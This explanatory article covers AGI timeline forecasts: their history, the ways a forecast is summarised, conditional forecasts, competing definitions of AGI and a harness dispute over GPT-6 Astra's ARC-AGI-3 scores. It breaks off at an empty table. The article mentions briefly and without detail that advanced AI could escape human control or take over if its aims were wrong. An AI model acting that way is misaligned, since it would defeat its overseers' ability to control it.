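# Short AGI timelines: what the belief says, why commentators split over it, and how it shapes reactions to AI companies' claims

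## Where talk of AGI timelines came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could match people at most or all intellectual work. A person's "timeline" is the set of probabilities they assign to when such a system, or some other stated milestone, might arrive, such as a 10% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2035. People who expect it within a few years have "short timelines". People have been predicting when machine intelligence will arrive for about as long as AI research has existed, but for most of that time the predictions came from a few mathematicians, novelists and computer scientists. By 2026, legislators, investors and the heads of AI companies were arguing over the dates in public.

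### From Good's machine to AI 2027

Later writers keep going back to a forecast by Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century, which amounts to a median forecast of 2000 at the latest. He also wanted it soon, and opened the paper by tying the survival of humanity to building it early.

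The century ended without one. Good's route to it didn't work out either. He expected that designers would first need to understand more about the brain or human thought, and he built much of his paper around a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning. The systems that revived the argument in the 2020s are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, and hardly anyone had forecast general ability from that direction. In between came other dates. The novelist Vernor Vinge put the event, which he called the Singularity, somewhere between 2005 and 2030, as Noahpinion, an economics blog, recalled in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

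Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security, but few readers noticed the term. In a passage reproduced on AI Stack Exchange, he described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace people in nearly any industrial or military operation. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin under the working title "Real AI". He feared the title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel (2011) admits that he didn't love the name but preferred it to "strong AI", which already had a meaning in philosophy and implied that every existing program was "weak". He also concedes that no real intelligence is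 ever totally general, a problem with the term that has complicated forecasts ever since.

Once the idea had a name, people began to poll experts about it. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers gave an even chance of this happening by around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts, a research group, later set a higher bar, asking machine-learning researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answer was 2060 in its 2022 survey. In its 2023 survey it was 2047, according to BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

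In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report on when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She used estimates of how much computation a human brain performs to work out how much it might take to train a program of similar ability. She did this under several assumptions, including one based on the whole course of evolution. Then she projected chip prices, the efficiency of training methods and how much someone might be willing to spend, to find the year when the training run would become affordable. Her median estimate was about 2050. Unlike a poll, this method let critics identify which input they disputed.

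*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes month by month how a fictional company hands its research over to AI systems. By about the end of 2027, the company reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. The scenario went viral, and many people who had never read a forecasting report first came across the idea of a short timeline there.

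### Who argues about it

Leaders of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, tend to predict that AGI will arrive soon. In 2025, according to BlueDot Impact, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei was "confident" that very powerful AI would arrive within two to three years. These leaders see unreleased models, but they may also benefit financially from such predictions, because their companies sell AI products and, in Anthropic's case, shares.

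Forecasters close to AI safety often give similar dates but draw much grimmer conclusions. They mainly worry that advanced AI could escape human control. The best-known of them is Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project. In November 2026 he wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all", and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opens with this remark. This group overlaps with the companies. Paul Christiano, one of the most alarmed people Mother Jones quotes, sits on OpenAI's board.

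Superforecasters come from outside the AI field and have a proven record of accurate probability forecasts in tournaments. The name comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project found them among thousands of volunteers. Their record covers questions that resolve within months or a few years, so it is debatable how well it applies to a technology that nobody has yet seen.

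Academic researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive. The AI Impacts surveys reflect the broad middle of the field, which expects it later than the labs do. Some of the field's most honoured members have moved much closer to the labs' estimates. After ChatGPT came out, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, cut his estimate from many decades to as little as five years.

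Critics of the industry mostly decline to predict when AGI will arrive. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, is one example. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's call for slower development by asking why the industry should police itself at all. He thinks that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that new technologies bend "toward money". Someone who shares this view will treat a company's forecast as part of its business before treating it as evidence.

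### The tools for measuring progress

All these people argue from a few kinds of measurement. The simplest is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, contains 2,500 questions from more than 1,000 specialists. OpenAI's model o1 scored 8% on it, and its successor o3 scored 20% only months later. Once the best models score near the top of a benchmark, researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart and have to write a harder one. Benchmarks also favour problems that a computer can mark. Salvaggio's main complaint in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is that ability on problems that fit on a test need not carry over to the rest of research.

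Exam scores are a poor guide to AI agents. An agent is a model that developers have set up to act on its own for minutes or hours, running programs, looking at the results and deciding what to do next. People want to know how big a job they can give an agent before it gets stuck.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, built the time horizon to answer that. According to the Indian Express, METR's researchers put together a set of software tasks, such as debugging code, setting up a server or training a small AI model. They hired expert developers to do the tasks and recorded how long each one took, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. Agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR can fit a curve that links the human time for a task to the agent's chance of success. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a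 50% chance of success.

METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. This means the model should complete about half of the programming tasks that would take a skilled person that long. The model itself may take far less time or far more. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it should complete four times in five, was much shorter, at 27 minutes.

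If the curve has the logistic shape that METR uses, the 50% and 80% horizons determine all of it. The chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes is then 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% horizon, here 289 minutes, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For the chance to be 80% at 27 minutes, *b* has to be about 0.58. The model would then fail roughly three in ten one-hour tasks, even though its horizon is nearly five hours. Headlines about the horizon rarely mention this. The horizon estimate was also imprecise, with an upper bound above 20 hours, which METR attributed to having too little test data. METR has since measured the model again on a newer set of tasks.

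The chart of these horizons became famous because they rose so steadily, doubling about every seven months at first and faster later. But its tasks come from programming and AI research, so a five-hour horizon doesn't measure how well an agent would handle five hours of a nurse's or a lawyer's work. Ramez Naam, a sceptic of imminent superintelligence, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even within computing, agents manage much shorter tasks in real jobs than on METR's tests.

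Any single benchmark is useful only for a short time, so a capabilities index combines many. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its statistical model estimates each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the observed scores. Two systems can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other systems' results link the benchmarks used. Each system receives a single score. The scale has no natural unit, so only the differences between systems' scores, and the speed at which the best score rises, are informative.

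Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI, which is the source of one of the most disputed figures of 2026. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the models had been gaining ten points a year, they would now gain nineteen. That doesn't establish whether their useful ability is growing nearly twice as fast, because the scale doesn't define how much useful ability a point represents.

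### Why the question became urgent in 2026

The intelligence explosion had been a theoretical idea for sixty years when, in 2026, AI companies began to publish figures that bear on it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the source of the 1.9 figure, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning, and OpenAI's own data, released two weeks later, showed only a small rise in its rate of progress. If AI really is speeding up AI research, past rates of progress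 are a poor guide to the next few years, and even a forecaster who had settled on 2045 has a reason to reconsider. KSL reported that Amodei had already asked the industry in September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". At the end of November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legal speed limits on AI that builds its successors, though he still rejected a halt. He said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Representative Greg Casar replied in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that he wanted a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and he had a bill ready with Senator Bernie Sanders.

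## What it means to hold a short timeline

Kokotajlo's timeline is a spread of probability over many dates, even though he sounded as if he had named one when he wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all". He had put more of the probability on 2027 than before. A timeline is short if it gives the milestone at least an even chance of arriving within about five years. The rest of the probability can lie anywhere, so someone with a short timeline can consistently think there is a one in ten chance that AGI is more than 25 years away.

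People seldom describe the whole spread, though. They give a number, and the same number can summarise very different beliefs.

### What "AGI in N years" can report

A short forum note, *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, begins with its author's confusion about what the "two years" measures. The author's first guess was the mean: take each possible waiting time, multiply it by its probability and add up the results. But people might never build AGI, perhaps because some other catastrophe comes first or because governments ban it for good. If *p* is the chance of "never", the mean is

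(1 − *p*) × (mean wait if AGI arrives) + *p* × ∞

and that is infinite however small *p* is. Someone who objects to counting "never" as an infinite wait does no better, because the waiting time then has no value at all in those cases and the mean is undefined.

One solution is to average only over the cases in which AGI arrives, which gives a conditional mean. The note's guess is that most people instead mean the median, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. A median exists as long as the chance that AGI never arrives is below 50%. A reader replied that they usually think of the mode, the single most likely date, and that modes tend to make timelines look shorter. Others quote an early percentile, such as the date by which they see a 10% chance of AGI, because they'd want to be ready by then.

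Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone's forecast of the wait for AGI follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The median is 8 years, and sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is 1. About two thirds of the probability then lies between 2.9 and 21.7 years. The distribution rises quickly to an early peak and falls slowly.

| What the person reports | Calculation | Wait | Date |
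|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 8 × e^(−1.28) | 2.2 years | early 2029 |
| Mode | 8 × e^(−1) | 2.9 years | end of 2029 |
| Median | 8 | 8 years | end of 2034 |
| Mean | 8 × e^(1/2) | 13.2 years | early 2040 |
| 90th percentile | 8 × e^(1.28) | 28.8 years | late 2055 |

This person could truthfully tell one journalist 2029, another 2034 and a third 2040 without changing their mind in between. They don't have a short timeline, even though the 2029 answer sounds like one, because they see only about a 16% chance of AGI within three years and about 32% within five. Even the most likely calendar years have a chance of about 8% each.

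If the same person instead gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds AGI, and all the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the plain mean becomes infinite. The mean conditional on AGI being built stays at 13.2 years, and the median moves from 8 years to 9.2. A median depends little on what somebody thinks about the distant future, which is a good reason for forecasters to prefer it.

I chose a lopsided curve for a reason

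Published AGI forecasts peak early and have a long tail of later dates. The AI Futures Project attributes the skew in its own forecasts partly to slower growth in computing power and human labour in the later years. A reader of *A Bear Case*, an essay sceptical of fast progress, gives a related explanation. AI companies have scaled up quickly by raising more and more money, but around 2030 that will run out, and progress will slow to the speed at which chips improve. A year before 2030 therefore has a better chance of producing the breakthrough than a year after it. Because the mode of such a forecast comes before the median, a person who gives the mode will seem to expect AGI sooner than someone with identical beliefs who gives the median.

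### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

Much of the public argument over *AI 2027* is about this difference. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past median forecasts for AGI from Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in January 2024, when the team began the scenario's first draft, and 2028 by the time it was published in April 2025. Lifland's median at publication was 2031. So when the scenario came out, neither of them thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027.

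Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that the team kept the year because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, and because "it would be annoying to change". Lifland was less definite in AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview. He said the team had tried to depict what it thought most likely on the most important points, including timelines, but that one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode.

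The choice caused trouble nine months later, when several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. The AI Futures Project objected that they had compared the old mode with new medians. Some had also mistaken the default date on the project's website, which came from Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The delay was real, but the newspapers measured it from the wrong starting point. The project admits that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and reporters could understandably take the title *AI 2027* as a prediction for 2027.

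The median forecasts then moved earlier. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The bigger change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

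That makes 2027 a median-style claim again, for the first time since early 2025, but for a narrower milestone than AGI. A newspaper reporting that forecasters had returned to their original date would be confusing two ways of summarizing a forecast and two different events.

### Forecasts with an "if" attached

The November forecast also has a condition in brackets: "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". It is easy to skip, and it can change the answer. Suppose a forecaster gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down on purpose, and a 10% chance if somebody does. Suppose they also think a slowdown has a 30% chance. Their overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. "Probably in 2027" was true under the condition and is false without it. (The numbers are invented.)

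Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI in his newsletter TheZvi, makes the same point, that timelines get longer if labs or governments act together to limit the pace. This condition matters more than usual because the forecasters are also calling for a pause. If they get one and the predicted events don't happen in 2027, the forecast won't have failed, since it never covered that case. A forecaster who wants to warn people about what happens if they do nothing has to assume that they do nothing, though critics may find the condition convenient.

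Other groups attach more conditions to their forecasts. Sentinel, a team of forecasters, estimated when superintelligence would arrive if neither governments nor the companies themselves slowed development and no catastrophe occurred. Its estimate ran from 2028 to 2050, with a "median of medians" of 2039. Allowing for a slowdown or a catastrophe would push the date back.

A condition of a different kind appears in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked a panel of experts for the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, under a demanding definition. The median answer was 80%. It then asked for the year, supposing that this happens, and the median answer was 2050. The heading above the result speaks of "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which sounds like an even chance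 by 2050. It isn't, because the second answer leaves out the futures in which AGI doesn't arrive this century. To put them back, multiply:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

So the panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute's other conditional figures, 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, become about 20% and 60% overall. The overall chance then reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s.

These figures are rough, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the individual products. For example, three panellists might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 50%, 30% and 80%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 24% and 76%, with a median of 30%. Calculating the size of this error requires the individual answers.

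### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, thinks the debate between short and long timelines is badly framed. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from earlier in 2026, he argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of years rather than hold a short or long timeline. His first reason is that well-informed people from different fields disagree about the date, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that most of the others see things less clearly. His second is that many people on both sides already have wide distributions.

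Ord's best example is Kokotajlo's forecast, from before the November update, of when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Split by American presidential term, the probability is 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A policymaker who heard "four years" would probably picture something between three and five. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" would be a better summary, though he grants that it understates what the forecast contains.

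Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He also compares three 2023 forecasts of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Epoch AI co-founder Ege Erdil. The medians were far apart, with Erdil's much later than the others, but the curves had the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and covered many of the same years.

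The log-normal example shows that two people's forecasts can overlap heavily even when their medians are far apart. If both use a sigma of 1, and one has a median of 4 years and the other 12, their distributions overlap by 58%, though only the first person has a short timeline. The first gives a 61% chance that three years will pass without AGI, and the second gives 92%. If that happens, an observer who initially trusted them equally should favour the second by only 60 to 40, so three years without AGI are weak evidence against the person with the short timeline. AGI arriving within those three years would be much stronger evidence in that person's favour, and the same observer should then favour them by more than 80 to 20.

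Ord suspects that much of the disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. Those who worry about catastrophe talk about the next few years because the stakes are so high if AGI comes then. More conservative people say that 10 to 20 years is likelier than "just a few", and Ord believes both points.

His argument from disagreement is weaker than his argument from the forecasters' own curves, because it works only if the people who disagree are peers. Somebody who has spent years on the evidence may reasonably give less weight to an expert who hasn't looked at it, and each side in this debate tends to think that of the other. New evidence can also narrow a distribution. By November, according to TheZvi, AI Futures gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That is a lot of probability for a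 little over a year, but it still leaves at least a one in three chance of a later arrival. Mowshowitz worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility. He put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought it was a bad plan to have no fallback for a later arrival.

### How "short" has moved

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that the meaning of these labels has changed. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Toner (2025) recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within a lifetime, perhaps within 10 or 20 years, so the world should start preparing. Their opponents said there was no sign of it in the next 30 years or so, and that preparing would be a waste of time. A 2016 post took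 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

That claim concerns an early percentile. So both the number of years and the kind of summary have changed. "Short" once meant a chance worth preparing for within two decades, and it now usually means a median, or at least a mode, within a few years. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland in 2021 gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He could have argued on the "short" side under the old usage, though his timeline was very long by the current one.

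At the other end, Ord's example of a long timeline is Erdil's median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord also cites a graph of forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, where the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. Timelines have shortened further since. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that people who fear rogue superintelligence used to expect it in perhaps a decade and now talk about the next few years, although most still don't mean the next few months.

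A reader of Toner's essay objected that long timelines have become short only among the people Toner knows in tech. The reader wrote that two months earlier, when somebody asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs, they laughed and said "not in our lifetimes". The physicists may not have kept up with AI, though people in tech may not know how hard physics is, as the reader says. Either way, the claim that "even the sceptics now say 20 years" covers a fairly small group of sceptics.

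### Belief, statement and conduct

Outsiders can't directly observe whether someone believes in a short timeline. They can observe only what that person says and does, and both can differ from the belief.

Stated timelines can mislead for ordinary reasons. Some people haven't worked out their own numbers. In a comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster gave a median of early 2031 and a 25th percentile of mid 2028 for the full automation of AI research, but said that on closer examination these numbers didn't describe their views very accurately, and that the views weren't "that stable on reflection". People also report different kinds of range. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) uses guessed 80% intervals because the researchers on the chart hadn't all given the same kind. And a public figure may, without saying anything false, pick whichever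 summary suits the purpose, such as a mode to alarm people or a median to reassure them.

Bets put money at stake, but they measure belief badly when the event in question could change what money is worth. Someone who gives AGI an even chance within five years, and thinks a dollar won afterwards will be worth a quarter as much as a dollar today, will only risk one dollar to win at least four. An outsider would infer from those odds that this person puts the chance of AGI at 20%, not 50%. The usual fix is for the sceptic to pay now and the believer to pay back more if AGI hasn't arrived by the agreed date, but the sceptic then has to trust that the believer will still have the money.

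Betting also gives people a reputation, which can outlast the belief behind the bets. In *Updating my AI timelines*, one forecaster describes offering bets to people with short timelines and then feeling that others saw them as "a long AI timelines guy", which they had never set out to be. Within months they had changed their mind, and they wrote the post partly to correct that impression.

Savings are also hard to interpret, because the same forecast can lead one person to save less and another to save more. In February 2024, Kokotajlo said he expected to need his money within about three years, because he put the chance of AGI by then at 50%. Another person with the same forecast might save more, expecting wages to collapse and investments to become the only income left.

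Career choices depend on payoffs as well as probabilities. Ord, for example, hesitated to write *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close, and later assumed there was no time for another book. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have an effect, counting the planning, the writing, the wait for the publisher and at least a year for people to read it. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. For someone who sees an even chance, it would keep about half. Even then, the book is still worth writing if it is more than twice as good as the next best thing that person could do.

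Someone can prepare for early AGI without expecting it. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor should prepare for an eruption even while thinking it unlikely. Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for AI that arrives early, though his median forecast is 2038.

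## What counts as AGI

Forecasters who give a date for AGI are often forecasting different events. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for AI that can take over AI research, Ord's 2038 for AI powerful enough to transform civilisation, and Erdil's 2045 for the automation of remote work. The confusion is old. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

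GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good test case for definitions of AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies, which will depend heavily on the definition they use.

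### Matching a human mind

Many definitions compare an AI system with a person. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), sets out a scale based on performance (how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). An "Emerging" system matches or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody.

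To be a Competent AGI, a system has to reach the 50th percentile on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think this level best matches what people had usually meant by AGI. In September 2023 they put ChatGPT one level below it. They didn't say which tasks to include or how many a system must pass, but they expected the share to be very high but short of 100%, since people count as generally intelligent despite failing at some tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, adds a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

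*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), published by 33 researchers in October 2025, defines AGI as a system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of data on how people's results on different mental tests correlate. There are ten: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

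GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing long-term memories. A tester might check this by asking the system about a film they showed it the previous weekend. Developers often work around the gap by giving a model a large context window, which lets it process a lot of text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think this one fails on jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

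They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 and still have something like amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers an alternative to simple addition that penalises weak abilities. The general idea is to replace the ordinary average with a power mean. If *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the marks for the ten abilities, each as a fraction of full marks, the score is

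((*x*₁^*p* + … + *x*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. With *p* = ½, it scores 49%. As *p* approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and GPT-5's score falls to 0% because one of its marks is zero. The same test results can therefore put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it. Choosing *p* means deciding how far a strength should make up for a weakness, which can't be settled by psychology.

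ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, judges systems more by how they learn than by what they can already do. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reserves the term AGI for a system that could learn everything people can, as efficiently as they do. A model that had memorised every textbook could fail this standard if it needed a thousand attempts to learn a game that a child picks up in five.

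### Doing the work, or changing the world

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that this offers something to measure, but they see two problems. Some intelligent activity has no clear price, and the definition seems to require that somebody puts the system to work, which laws or customs may prevent even if the system is good enough. They match the charter's threshold to their Exceptional level, two steps above Competent, which would make OpenAI's definition a good deal stricter than the ordinary one.

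OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used a cruder economic test, treating AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also make billions.

Other definitions, such as Cotra's "transformative AI", are based on an AI system's effects rather than its scores on tests of memory or reasoning. Ord's threshold is the point when AI can change civilisation dramatically. His examples are AI that could take over if its aims were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These definitions describe changes that governments and citizens would want warning of. But it is hard to tell at the time whether a system meets them, because the effects of a technology can take years to appear, and an experiment to confirm that an AI system could take over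 the world would be dangerous.

### Milestones written for forecasters

Forecasters want questions that can be settled, and the forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known ones about AGI. To count as "weakly general" AI in the first, a single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and do well on a set of sentences whose pronouns are hard to interpret. It also has to score in roughly the top quarter on the math section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

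The site's question on the first "general" AI system has much harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound as well as text, score highly on a broad exam and on programming problems, and control a robot to assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. A forecaster who expects AI to master office work long before robots master delicate assembly should therefore give two very different dates.

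The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The question did not involve robots, and the panel's median answer was 2050.

The AI Futures Project chose its milestones because of its interest in AI research. An AI counts as an automated coder if an AI company would rather give up its programmers than the AI, and as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) if the company would rather give up its human researchers. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, and could automate all white-collar work. Each milestone covers a wider range of work than the one before, and the first two could arrive while AI is still poor at many other jobs. In principle, a company could discover that it had reached SAR by deciding whether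 it would rather keep its researchers or the AI, though outsiders might hear of it late.

### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The evidence people cited most often for Astra being AGI came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and even the goal by trying things. People can solve every game, and ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many moves people need. The system's score therefore depends partly on how few moves it wastes.

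A language model needs a harness to play such a game. The harness is a program that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what information it retains between turns. ARC Prize scored Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

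Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Those scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but even with both at the lowest setting that included any reasoning, Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter. More reasoning hardly changed the score with the Provider Adapter, which kept Astra's earlier reasoning for it. Astra seems to have struggled with the Standard harness mostly because it lost track of what it had already worked out.

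OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, solved all six levels once OpenAI retained its reasoning and compressed its conversations. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the 99.9% and called it close to the maximum.

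Many news reports then compared this 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's coverage did this too, and gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement. Strands Agents, a software vendor, has since claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% using the Strands harness, against an official 30.16%. The claim is unverified, and the two scores may not come from the same games. If it holds up, the harness raised Opus 5's score by more than a new model raised OpenAI's under standard conditions.

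Both harnesses test something worth knowing. People playing the game remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so OpenAI can fairly say that the Standard harness puts its model at a disadvantage people don't have. But memory is one of the abilities a general intelligence is supposed to have, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness. The 99.9% is more useful to a buyer who wants to know what Astra can do, and the 62.7% is more useful to someone comparing companies' models.

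ARC Prize didn't call the model AGI on the basis of either number. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, which the foundation hadn't expected and called a major milestone. But when it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reported. Cost also matters if efficiency is part of the definition. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, and ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game before bonuses, so the same sum would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts.

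### Astra by the other definitions

ARC-AGI-3 bears on only some of the definitions. Against the whole list, Astra does roughly as follows.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
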